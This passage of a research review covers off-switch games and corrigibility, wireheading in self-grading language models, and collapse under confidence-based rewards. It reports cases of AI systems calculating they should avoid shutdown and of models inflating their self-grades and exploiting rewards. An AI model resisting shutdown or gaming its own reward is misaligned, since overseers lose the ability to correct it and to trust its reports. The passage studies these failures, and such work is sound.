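| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | almost 0 |
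| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 35% |

At a standard deviation of 0.1, the gain is only about five billionths, and one human error in a hundred million decisions would remove it.

The value of waiting depends on which mistakes a human makes as well as how many. Real people probably make more mistakes about close decisions than about obvious ones, which strengthens the case for waiting. Suppose a human got every action worth between −0.31 and 0.31 wrong and every other action right. With a standard deviation of 1, this human would err in about 22 per cent of cases, but each error would lose little value, and waiting would still be worth about 0.66.

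*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how hard it is to give the robot the right amount of uncertainty. A robot that is too sure of what the human wants, and knows that the human makes mistakes, has little reason to let itself be switched off. One that is too unsure will keep asking and be of little use. The table leaves out this second problem because it doesn't count the demands on the human's attention.

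A robot becomes more certain as it learns from the human. If it starts with a standard deviation of 1 and gets ten independent readings of U, each with noise of variance 1, its standard deviation falls to about 0.3. If its estimate is still 0.5, it will then act without waiting when the human's error rate is only a little over 1 per cent. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Milli and colleagues regarded this as a feature and Carey regarded it as a bug. Ignoring an unreliable human gives that human more of what they want if the robot's estimate is accurate, but the robot is judging its own accuracy.

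### Wrong beliefs and private information

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that the incentive to defer disappears too easily. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine is uncertain about its reward and learns about it by interacting with a person. Carey gives scenarios in which a programmer's error in specifying the possible rewards removes the machine's reason to obey a shutdown command.

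A small version of the off-switch game shows how this can happen. Suppose the action is really worth −2, but the programmer's list of possible goals includes only goals that make it worth 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The robot is uncertain which of the three is right, but all are positive, so waiting for a faultless human to decide is worth exactly as much as acting. If there is any chance that the human will shut it down by mistake, acting is better. Pressing the switch can't convince the robot that the action is bad, because the press would be a mistake under every goal it considers possible.

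More uncertainty among the listed goals wouldn't help, because the right one is missing. A robot that lists every possible goal can still be overconfident. Its incentive to wait depends on the uncertainty it calculates, which may be far from the uncertainty it should have. If the standard deviation should be 1 but the robot believes it is 0.1, it sees no benefit in waiting and loses the 0.20 that waiting would have gained.

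Carey would prefer systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. This is much easier to check than an entire set of beliefs about human goals, but Carey also found difficulties with simple ways of guaranteeing obedience under such assumptions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out what a solution would have to achieve in a version of the game where the robot can block or cause its own shutdown. The robot should do neither, people should be able to switch it off safely, and it should otherwise do its job well. Preventing resistance is not enough, because a robot that prefers being off would not resist shutdown but would be useless.

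Deference can also fail when the robot's beliefs are correct. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL system follows shutdown requests under certain conditions, including that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows what the human has observed. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let the human and the AI system each have private information, and found that even a system assisting a perfectly rational human should sometimes avoid being switched off.

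Suppose an action is worth X + Y. Only the robot sees X, which is 3 or −1, and only the human sees Y, which is 2 or −2, with all four combinations equally likely. If the robot always waits for the human to decide, the human will allow the action when Y is 2 and stop it when Y is −2, because its average value is then −1. The average result of this policy is 1.5. But the human will sometimes stop an action worth 1, because the human can't see that X is 3. If the robot acts immediately when X is 3 and waits otherwise, the average rises to 1.75, which is the most the two could achieve if they shared all their information.

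Garber and colleagues showed that giving the human and the system more information, or more ability to communicate, never lowers the payoff they can achieve together. In the example, a robot that could show the human X could wait every time and still achieve 1.75. If it can't show X, the case for bypassing the human depends on how accurately the robot reads X. If it mistook −1 for 3 more than a third of the time, always waiting would be better, but a robot unaware of those mistakes would still calculate that it should act.

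## When an internal evaluation departs from the external reward

Matching a system's internal evaluation to the external reward as closely as possible may not always be best, even though a robot that misjudges its own accuracy can act against the interests of the people it works for. Byrnes has already given one reason, which is that a gap between the two can protect the designer's intentions. More generally, real systems have short lives, limited foresight and faulty models, and some of them earn more external reward by pursuing something other than that reward.

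### The optimal reward framework

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues separate two quantities that reinforcement learning usually treats as one. *Fitness* is what the designer wants or evolution selects for, and the *internal reward* is the signal the agent learns from. An animal's fitness is roughly its number of surviving offspring, while its internal rewards include the pleasures of eating and playing.

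Let F(h) be the fitness of a whole life history h, and let R be a set of possible internal rewards. The *optimal reward* is

r* = argmax over r in R of E[F(h)],

where the average covers the environments an agent might be born into and the lives it would lead there if it learned from r. This involves two searches, one inside the other. The outer search compares rewards across many lives. Within each life, the agent searches for ways to earn the reward it was born with, and never sees F.

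R includes a reward that pays out fitness as it accrues, so by definition the optimal reward does at least as well on average. The definition doesn't establish whether another reward does better, or by how much.

Singh and colleagues looked for one in a simulated 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms. Two boxes occupy two of the four corners throughout an agent's life. The agent can move, open a box or eat. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens one, it is half-open for a single step, and then the food escapes. The agent must eat at once or wait for the box to close again, which happens with probability 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds one to fitness. The agent is satisfied for one step after a meal and hungry the rest of the time.

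The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each action in each situation. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 internal rewards, each based only on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. In one condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and food was always available. The table compares the best reward they found for this condition with the best one that depended only on eating.

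| Situation | Best reward | Best reward based only on eating |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |

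The best reward function rewards the agent for opening a box, although opening a box doesn't itself increase fitness. Agents with this reward ate more over their lives than agents rewarded only for eating. They learned to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both, while the others mostly waited beside one box until it closed. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability to make running worthwhile, so the experiment shows that a reward for opening boxes can outperform one for eating alone, but not how often it would.

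In the other condition, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food for the first half. No agent could gain fitness in that time, but the best reward again favoured opening boxes. Agents with that reward had therefore learned where the boxes were and how to open them by the time the food arrived.

Even the reward based only on eating departed slightly from fitness. It included a small penalty for hunger, which encouraged exploration by making everything the agent had tried look worse than the things it hadn't. Without that penalty, agents did much worse. Under some other rewards, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat. Rewarding box-opening could therefore raise or lower fitness, depending on how large that reward was relative to the reward for eating.

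### Rewards that make up for a weakness

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argued that a separate internal reward helps because agents have limits, and they tested this by varying how many steps ahead a simulated bird could plan. The bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different one. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can see the worm, but from some places it needs eight steps to reach and eat it, so a bird that plans only three steps ahead often finds no plan that ends in eating the worm and has no reason to prefer one move to another.

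Sorg and colleagues gave the bird the internal reward

β₁ · (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. The second part pays the bird for doing something it hasn't done recently. They then searched for the best weights at each planning depth. With no planning, the bird moved at random and the reward made no difference. With a depth of eight or more, the designer's own reward was already as good as any other. In between, the mixed reward helped a great deal, and sometimes did as much good as planning two steps further.

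In another version, the bird can plan as far ahead as it likes but can't see the worm before reaching it. Its model treats what the bird currently sees as the whole situation, so it keeps predicting food where the bird has found food before.

| Bird | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | less than 0.01 |
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Best internal reward | 74.5 |
| Remembers which corridors it has checked | 115.3 |

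The bird rewarded only for eating gets stuck and finds just one or two worms in 200,000 steps. The best internal reward gives almost seven times as much weight to variety as to eating, even though the designer cares only about eating. The last bird keeps a belief state, and its performance shows the benefit of better memory. With a suitable reward, a bird with the faulty model achieved well over half of that performance, although its model was never corrected.

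The variety bonus depends only on what the bird has done. A further experiment used self-evaluation in a stricter sense, because the reward depended on how accurate the bird's own model was. A dark room lies across the short way to the food. The bird can't tell the room's two squares apart, and its model fails there. When rewarded only for eating, the bird kept entering and leaving on the same side because it expected it would sometimes come out on the other. It ate 13.8 worms per 1,000 steps. The best internal reward heavily penalised places where the bird's model had been wrong, so the bird took the long way round and ate 89.5. A bird that avoided the room could have eaten at most 90.3.

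A newborn bird's model is poor everywhere, so this penalty alone might have discouraged it from learning anything. Sorg and colleagues therefore added a small novelty bonus that faded as the bird gained experience. They also tested the weights from the dark room in a world where a fan blew the bird away from the worm. With those weights, the bird ate 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 33.5 when it was rewarded only for eating and 80.6 with weights chosen for that world.

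These results support the claim that a gap between the two rewards can compensate for a particular weakness. If the weakness disappears, the gap may become a defect. Suppose the bird that couldn't see the worm gained a memory of the corridors it had checked. It could then search efficiently, but most of its internal reward would still come from variety, so it would probably waste time. Sorg and colleagues chose the reward separately for each planning depth, so their results don't measure how much worse an agent would do if it kept its old reward after improving.

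### Evaluations that evolve

A designer can search for a good internal reward, but Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, left that search to simulated natural selection.

Each agent had two neural networks. The *evaluation network* converted what the agent sensed into a number for how good its situation was. The agent inherited this network's weights, which stayed fixed for life. The *action network* chose the agent's moves. The agent inherited its starting weights too, but learning then changed them, making a move more likely in similar situations if the evaluation rose after it and less likely if the evaluation fell. The agents had to find plants to eat and avoid carnivores, and the ones that did well reproduced. No trainer gave them a reward, so natural selection was the only outside check on either network.

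Ackley and Littman compared agents that had both learning and evolution with four other groups, which had learning only, evolution only, fixed random weights or purely random movement. Populations with both learning and evolution survived to the end of the simulation most often. However, the original study reported no statistical tests and few of its settings, according to Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), who rebuilt the simulation in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. They ran 4,000 trials for each group and stopped a trial when every agent had died or after 2,000 steps.

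| Agents | Mean survival, in steps | Trials that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 | 347 |
| Fixed weights | 905.4 | 133 |
| Random movement | 863.8 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 | 92 |

Agents with both learning and evolution still did best, but by only about 61 steps, and evolution alone did worse than random movement. Evolution may need more than 2,000 steps. More surprisingly, learning helped agents whose evaluations selection had never improved. One possible reason is that a trial lasted as long as any agent was alive, so a few agents whose evaluations happened to be useful could prolong it. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, agents with learning and evolution survived for 1,277.1 steps on average. This gain was bigger than the gain from adding evolution to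 learning in the original design.

Ackley and Littman also let one successful population run far beyond their original time limit, until it died out. They linked its long survival to the *Baldwin effect*, in which behaviour that early generations have to learn becomes innate over time. They linked its extinction to *shielding*, in which one part of an agent compensates for faults in another, so natural selection doesn't remove them.

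The first effect could help cause the second. Once agents are born with a tendency to approach plants, an evaluation that trains them to do so makes little difference to their survival. Mutations can then damage the evaluation without harming the agents that inherit it. The damage matters only if later generations need to learn again, when the evaluation may reinforce the wrong behaviour.

In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) looked more closely at how evolved evaluations differ from fitness. In Ackley and Littman's simulation, the evaluation network received the agent's health and energy directly, which made evaluation easy. Batali and Grundy gave their agents only an arbitrary code for each of 16 situations. Each situation changed fitness by +1, 0 or −1, and the agent's four actions led to other situations.

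After 200 generations in one of these worlds, a typical evaluation network gave high scores to all the situations worth +1 and low scores to all those worth −1, but it also gave high scores to three situations worth 0. One of these, situation 14, was useful to agents in situation 12, from which they couldn't reach anything worth +1. Two of the four actions available in situation 12 led to a loss. The agent's innate response was to take one of those two, but it learned from the inflated score to go to situation 14 instead.

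An accurate evaluation would also have ranked 14 above the harmful option. According to Batali and Grundy, exaggerations like this made useful lessons easier to learn and kept agents in a smaller part of the world, which they could then learn better. Some agents also learned to predict the results of their actions, often with errors that cancelled out errors in the evaluation. Batali and Grundy saw no benefit from accuracy in any of their worlds, but they tested only three very simple ones, and in some of them learning gave little or no advantage.

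Such a pair of errors is fragile, because an agent might behave worse if someone corrected its predictions but not its evaluation. In these two simulations, an agent's inherited evaluation stayed fixed for life, so only selection over later generations could change it.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Ackley and Littman's agents learned from changes in their evaluation, not from its level. A designer can add a similar signal to an ordinary reward without changing which policy is best, as Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999. Let Φ(s), called the *potential*, be any score for situations, and let γ be the *discount factor*, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives a bonus of

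F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is *potential-based shaping*. To see its effect on a whole life, suppose the agent passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. As long as Φ is bounded, the last uncancelled term shrinks to zero as the sum gets longer, and the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so the bonus changes the value of every policy by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

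For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot's kitchen and hall have potentials of 10 and 0. Going from the hall to the kitchen earns a bonus of 9, and going back brings a penalty of 10. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9, and the robot can't gain by going back and forth. If the designer instead gave 9 points for entering the kitchen and no penalty for leaving, the robot could earn points forever by going in and out.

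The guarantee therefore holds however bad the potential is, but it concerns only the best policy for an agent that counts its whole future. If a planner looks just d steps ahead, the last term doesn't disappear and the bonuses add up to

γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀).

The planner will then prefer plans that end in a situation with a high potential. If the potential Φ equals the true value of each situation, even a planner that looks only one step ahead can act perfectly. If Φ is wrong, the same planner can choose badly, although the error couldn't change the best policy for a planner with unlimited foresight.

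Singh and colleagues point out that shaping that preserves the best policy can speed up learning, but can't provide the lasting change in what an agent pursues that is sometimes needed. Such shaping has the same effect as starting a Q-learner with different initial values, which experience eventually overrides. The bird that couldn't see the worm already planned without a depth limit, and the best policy under its faulty model was to stay stuck, so a bonus that preserved that policy would not have helped it.

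### The noisy screen

A plain novelty bonus has no such guarantee. Designers often want an agent to explore, and an obvious method is to reward it whenever it observes something it failed to predict. This should work well in a fixed maze, because each corridor becomes predictable after a few visits and the bonus shrinks.

Suppose the maze also contains a screen that shows random static. The agent can never learn to predict the next frame, so the bonus never fades. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 per step, γ is 0.95, and the exit is ten steps away and gives a single reward of 1. Watching the screen forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2. Walking to the exit is worth about 0.6, plus at most 0.8 for surprises on the way. The best policy for the combined reward is therefore to watch the screen, and a more capable learner will only find that policy sooner.

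Whether counting visits works better than measuring surprise depends on what the agent counts. If it counts visits to a location, the bonus will shrink as the agent keeps returning to the screen, but if it counts each new picture as a new situation, the bonus will stay at its maximum.

A better solution is to distinguish randomness from mistakes. Suppose the screen shows either black or white with equal probability, and the agent correctly predicts a 50 per cent chance of black. Its error is +0.5 when black appears and −0.5 when white does. The squared error is 0.25 every time, so a bonus based on squared errors continues forever, but the signed errors average out to about zero. In their dark-room experiment, Sorg and colleagues averaged recent signed errors before squaring them, which would reduce the screen's score from 0.25 to about 0.013. They made the bird's movements partly random to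 check that this measure of model error distinguished ordinary chance from a faulty model. They used the measure as a penalty, but a curiosity bonus could use the same averaging.

This wouldn't make every novelty bonus harmless. A real screen might show an endless series of films, each of which the agent would predict badly at first but could learn to predict. Whether the agent should stop watching depends on what the external reward is for, and no measure of the agent's own errors contains that information.

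### When a critic's errors feed on themselves

In most of these cases, someone or something selected the internal reward for its effects. Another gap can open between the internal reward and the critic that predicts it, and nobody has to intend it. A critic usually learns from its own later predictions. After an action earns reward r and leads to situation s′, Q-learning moves the action's value towards

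r + γ max Q(s′, a),

where the maximum is over the actions available in s′. Because of the optimiser's curse, this maximum is usually too high, and the overestimate then becomes part of the target for the previous situation, and for the one before that.

The accumulated effect can be large. Suppose every situation offers ten equally good actions and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate then exceeds the average one by about 0.15. If every value is already too high by B, the new targets are too high by γ(B + 0.15), so the values stop rising only when

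B = γ(B + 0.15).

With γ = 0.95, B is about 2.9, or nineteen times the overestimate from a single choice. This assumes that new errors of the same size keep appearing. That tends to happen in a neural network, because adjusting one value also changes others. If the values are stored in a table instead, the errors can shrink as experience accumulates.

Even when value estimates are stored in a table, their errors may shrink very slowly. Hado van Hasselt showed this with a game of roulette in 2010, when he introduced *double Q-learning*. The player could make any of 170 one-dollar bets, each of which lost about five cents on average, or stop playing. After 100,000 rounds of updates with a commonly used learning rate, ordinary Q-learning's estimate for every bet was still more than 20 dollars.

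Double Q-learning uses two critics that learn from different samples of experience. To update the first, the system picks the action that the first critic rates highest in the next situation, but uses the second critic's value for that action. If the two critics have independent errors, this choice doesn't favour actions that the second critic overrates. In the roulette game, this removed any significant overestimation. The method can underestimate values instead, because the first critic sometimes rates an inferior action highest, and the target then reflects the value of that action rather than the best one.

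Many current systems add a second network, the *actor*, and train it to choose whatever the critic scores highest. Over many updates, the actor can learn to choose actions the critic overrates, even when there are too many possible actions to compare one by one. To reduce this risk, designers commonly train two critics and use the lower of their two estimates. If the critics' errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the lower estimate is about 0.56 too low on average, which offsets some of the actor's bias towards overrated actions.

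In 2025, Haotian Lin and colleagues still found persistent overestimation in agents that combine a critic with planning. The planner chooses the agent's actions, but the critic learns by scoring the actions of a separate actor, so it has to score actions that the agent has seldom tried. Lin and colleagues reduced the error by training the actor to stay closer to the planner's choices.

The critic heater can correct an overestimate by trying the setting, but a heater that learns only from last winter's log cannot. Its actor may settle on a setting that hardly appears in the log, so the log has no ratings to correct the critic's estimate. Its designer can deliberately make the critic pessimistic about settings with little data. The heater will then avoid some bad settings but also miss some good ones, and its estimates for unfamiliar settings will still differ from the reward.

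## What happens when a system's own verdict is its reward

A heater that learns only from last winter's log still learns from a person's ratings, whereas the self-grading heater learns only from its own marks, which it may be able to raise without keeping anyone warm. AI researchers call it *wireheading* when a system raises its measured reward by controlling the measurement instead of doing the task. The word comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected ordinary rewards such as food.

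Discussion of wireheading was mostly theoretical for a long time. Language models make wireheading easy to test, because they can write an answer and then grade it.

### Why a perfect grade beats honest work

Africa and Ting proved a short lemma about when wireheading is the best policy. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that one action always earns 1 and is available in every situation. Honest work earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1. With a discount factor of γ, a system that always takes the sure action earns

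1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

and no policy can earn more. A system that does one step of honest work, and then behaves as well as possible, earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is

1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r.

The sure action is therefore better by at least 1 − r, regardless of how heavily future rewards are weighted. If honest work earns at most 0.2, each step spent on it loses at least 0.8 in reward.

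This conclusion depends mostly on its assumptions, but a self-grading language model meets them easily. It outputs an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, and the grade is its reward. The model can give any answer a 1, so it doesn't have to find a weakness in the measurement.

The lemma describes a task incentive and doesn't show that training will find the best policy. It also implies nothing about the quality of the answer, because a system that gives itself a 1 gets the same reward whether its summary is good or nonsense.

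### What the ignored grade isolates

Africa and Ting tested the prediction on two open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

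In the control condition, the model wrote only an answer, and the reward was the external score. In the ignored-grade condition, it wrote an answer and then a grade, but the reward was still the external score. In the self-graded condition, it also wrote an answer and then a grade, but the grade was the reward.

Asking a model to grade itself might change its behaviour even if the grade doesn't affect the reward, so comparing the self-graded condition with the control alone would not isolate the effect of rewarding the grade. Because the ignored-grade condition uses the same prompts and the same two steps as the self-graded condition, any further inflation in the self-graded condition must come from the grade's control over the reward.

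On summarisation, the self-graded reward rose to about 0.95, while accuracy was only about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting define inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. Inflation on summarisation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when training ignored it. On sentiment, inflation was only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. When training ignored the grade, inflation on sentiment and arithmetic was near zero or negative.

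More than half of the inflation on summarisation therefore occurred without any reward for it. Africa and Ting call this baseline overconfidence, but the gap of 0.55 may exaggerate it. A good one-sentence summary can share few words with the reference, so a grade of 0.75 and a ROUGE score of 0.20 could both be reasonable. The difference of 0.37 between the two conditions is more informative, because both used the same scoring. If accuracy in the ignored-grade condition was also about 0.20, higher grades account for about 0.22 of that difference and worse summaries for about 0.15.

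The summaries could get worse because nothing rewarded good ones. The learning rule compares each reward with a running average of past rewards. If the reward is above that average, the rule makes both the answer and the grade more likely. While grades vary, the rule reinforces whatever answers happen to come before high grades. Once nearly every grade is 1, the reward equals the average and the updates are tiny, so nothing pushes the answers back towards quality.

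On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75 per cent of the sums right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat doing the task and inflating the grade as rewards that add up. That doesn't quite fit their design, in which a correct answer adds nothing to the reward once the grade is 1. Mistral may have kept an ability that training on this reward did nothing to remove. It may also have graded correct sums higher early in training, which would have reinforced them. In either case, good performance on the task doesn't show that a system's self-grades are accurate.

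The experiment covers two fairly small models and the simplest form of tampering. The ignored-grade condition removes the immediate reward for inflating grades, but it can't rule out the indirect motives that Africa and Ting warn about in more capable models, such as influencing deployment or hiding capabilities.

### Certainty as a reward

A written grade is easy to falsify. Several research groups have instead rewarded a model for a kind of confidence that can be calculated from its output probabilities. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position t, it gives every token j in its vocabulary a probability p_t(j). Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a measure called *self-certainty*:

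C = −(1/(T·|V|)) Σₜ Σⱼ ln(|V| · p_t(j)),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. It measures how far the model's probabilities are, on average, from treating all tokens as equally likely.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. If each has a probability of 0.25 at some position, self-certainty there is 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 2.08. The formula doesn't take into account which token is correct, so a model that gives 97 per cent to a wrong token still scores about 2.08.

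Rewarding a language model for its own confidence could help because models tend to be less confident on problems they find hard, so their confident answers are more often right. Zhao and colleagues based a training method called Intuitor on this correlation. It uses *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a standard algorithm in which the model writes several answers to one problem, and training makes each answer more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the group's average. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Intuitor uses the model's self-certainty instead, so it needs no answer key.

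The table shows the percentage of problems that a model called Qwen2.5-3B solved before and after training on mathematics.

| Reward in training | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

The model trained on self-certainty did almost as well on mathematics as the one trained on correct answers, and better on programming, which neither had trained on. It also learned faster. After ten updates, it solved 81.1 per cent of the school problems and 61.8 per cent of the competition problems, compared with 75.8 and 59.6 per cent for the other model. Both of its scores at that point were slightly higher than in the main results.

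Zhao and colleagues also compared two ways of calculating the reward. When a frozen copy of the original model did the scoring, the model in training learned to exploit the reward at around update 100 by appending a second problem that it had already solved, and its accuracy collapsed. The added text raised the score because self-certainty is averaged over all the tokens in an answer. If 200 tokens of real work average 15 and 200 tokens of familiar text average 25, the whole answer scores 20. When the scorer changed along with the model, Zhao and colleagues reported no sign that the model was exploiting its reward.

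### Why the gains run out

Later studies, which often trained models for longer, contradicted the earlier results. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B for confidence, measured in three ways. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, in some cases to below its starting level, though a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 kept improving. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, such as giving answers in the required form, and reasoning improved only a little. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little or got worse.

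Zhang and colleagues proved that all three rewards reduce the model's *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable its next token is, though two of the proofs require simplified models. Predictability helps a model that rambles, but reasoning also needs points where several continuations are plausible, often marked by words such as "but", "wait" or "because". These words became rarer during training.

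Another internal reward is *majority voting*. The model writes several answers, and each answer that matches the most common one earns 1. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. Suppose p is the share of answers that match the majority, and β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the current model. The best policy under this reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β):

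p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p).

Real updates cover only part of the distance, but they move in the same direction. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40 per cent of the time and the right answer 30 per cent. If β is 1 and each update covers the full distance, the wrong answer's share rises to 64, 83 and then 93 per cent, while the right answer's share falls to about 3 per cent. If the more common answer had been right, the same updates would have corrected most of the errors. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof that majority voting drives a model towards its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is true.

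He and colleagues checked this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems with a confidence reward. On 22 problems, the model only became more certain of the answer it already favoured. On the other three, its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

This explains why the gains stop, but not why accuracy can fall to zero. If training only strengthened each problem's original majority answer, accuracy would level off at the share of problems for which that answer was right. A majority vote is usually more accurate than a single answer, so the model should end up better than it started. According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), voting provides a useful signal only if it has this advantage. The advantage disappears as the model's answers become alike, because a vote among identical answers is no more accurate than any one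 of them.

The proof by He and colleagues assumes that the majority answer to each problem never changes. In practice, it can change for every problem at once, because the same weights produce all the answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-3B after 846 updates of training on science questions with majority voting. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also found the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All its attempts agreed, so each earned the full reward.

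This kind of collapse can leave the reasoning largely intact. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models trained on mathematics with majority voting did about as well on programming and general knowledge after the collapse as before it. The models had probably learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the final-answer box, but otherwise reasoned much as before.

### Short templates and repeated text

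How a model collapses depends on how the designer measures confidence. If the reward is the probability of the whole answer, the model learns to give short answers, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of each token. At 0.9 per token, ten tokens have a joint probability of about 0.35 and a hundred tokens about 0.00003. Averaging over the tokens removes this bias but lets the model raise its average by repeating predictable text. He and colleagues saw both effects. Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly in their tests.

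Self-certainty is an average too, but it can still favour short answers. If 90 tokens of an answer have a certainty of 25 and ten tokens at the turning points of the argument have a certainty of 5, the average is 23. Cutting those ten tokens raises it to 25.

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, observed this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. With self-certainty as its only reward, the model's answers shrank from about 990 tokens to templates of about 100, and its entropy dropped from 2.4 to 0.08 by update 60. Accuracy peaked between updates 40 and 60 and later fell to zero. The length of training probably explains part of the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues, since 60 updates is about one pass through the training problems and Joarder and colleagues continued for nearly six. The larger Qwen2.5-7B also failed, staying close to its original accuracy for 80 updates but falling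 to zero by update 100 on both school and competition mathematics.

Programming is a harder test for internal rewards, because two correct programs can look entirely different, which makes a vote among them difficult to define. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include two of Intuitor's original developers, compared four confidence rewards with a reward for passing tests. Each was used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. The best confidence reward brought the model to 16.6 per cent on LiveCodeBench at update 30, while the reward for passing tests brought it to 15.4 per cent at update 100. But scores under every confidence reward then levelled off or declined, and the score under self-certainty fell to 9.3 per cent by update 200.

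The outputs also shrank, from an average of about 7,300 tokens at update 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at update 100 with the confidence rewards, compared with about 5,300 with the tests. Jin and colleagues also tried using self-certainty as a warm-up before training on test results, but this gave no significant improvement over using the tests from the start.

### Combining two signals

Joarder and colleagues rewarded each answer for the share of other attempts that agreed with it, a majority-voting measure that doesn't consider the reasoning, and for its self-certainty, which doesn't consider the answer. They reasoned that each reward might stop the model from exploiting the other, since a short template shouldn't get much agreement across varied problems and a rambling text that ends in 0 shouldn't score high on self-certainty. They put the two rewards on the same scale before adding them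 because self-certainty otherwise outweighed agreement.

When rewarded for agreement alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 75 per cent accuracy on school mathematics at update 60, but fell from 71.8 per cent to zero between updates 120 and 140. With the combined reward, accuracy collapsed later, falling from 56.6 to 1.1 per cent between updates 240 and 260, after the model had found outputs that satisfied both signals.

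Joarder and colleagues therefore added a restraint called KL-Cov, which penalises changes to the probabilities of the 2 per cent of tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy. These are mainly tokens that are already likely and appear in answers with high rewards. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy each model kept at the end of training, first for school mathematics and then for competition mathematics.

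| Model and number of updates | Correct answers | Self-certainty alone | Both signals with KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 340 | 98% / 95% | 0% / 0% | 89% / 92% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 340 | 98% / 99% | 0% / 1% | 95% / 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 240 | 99% / 97% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 200 | 99% / 98% | 81% / 82% | 98% / 96% |

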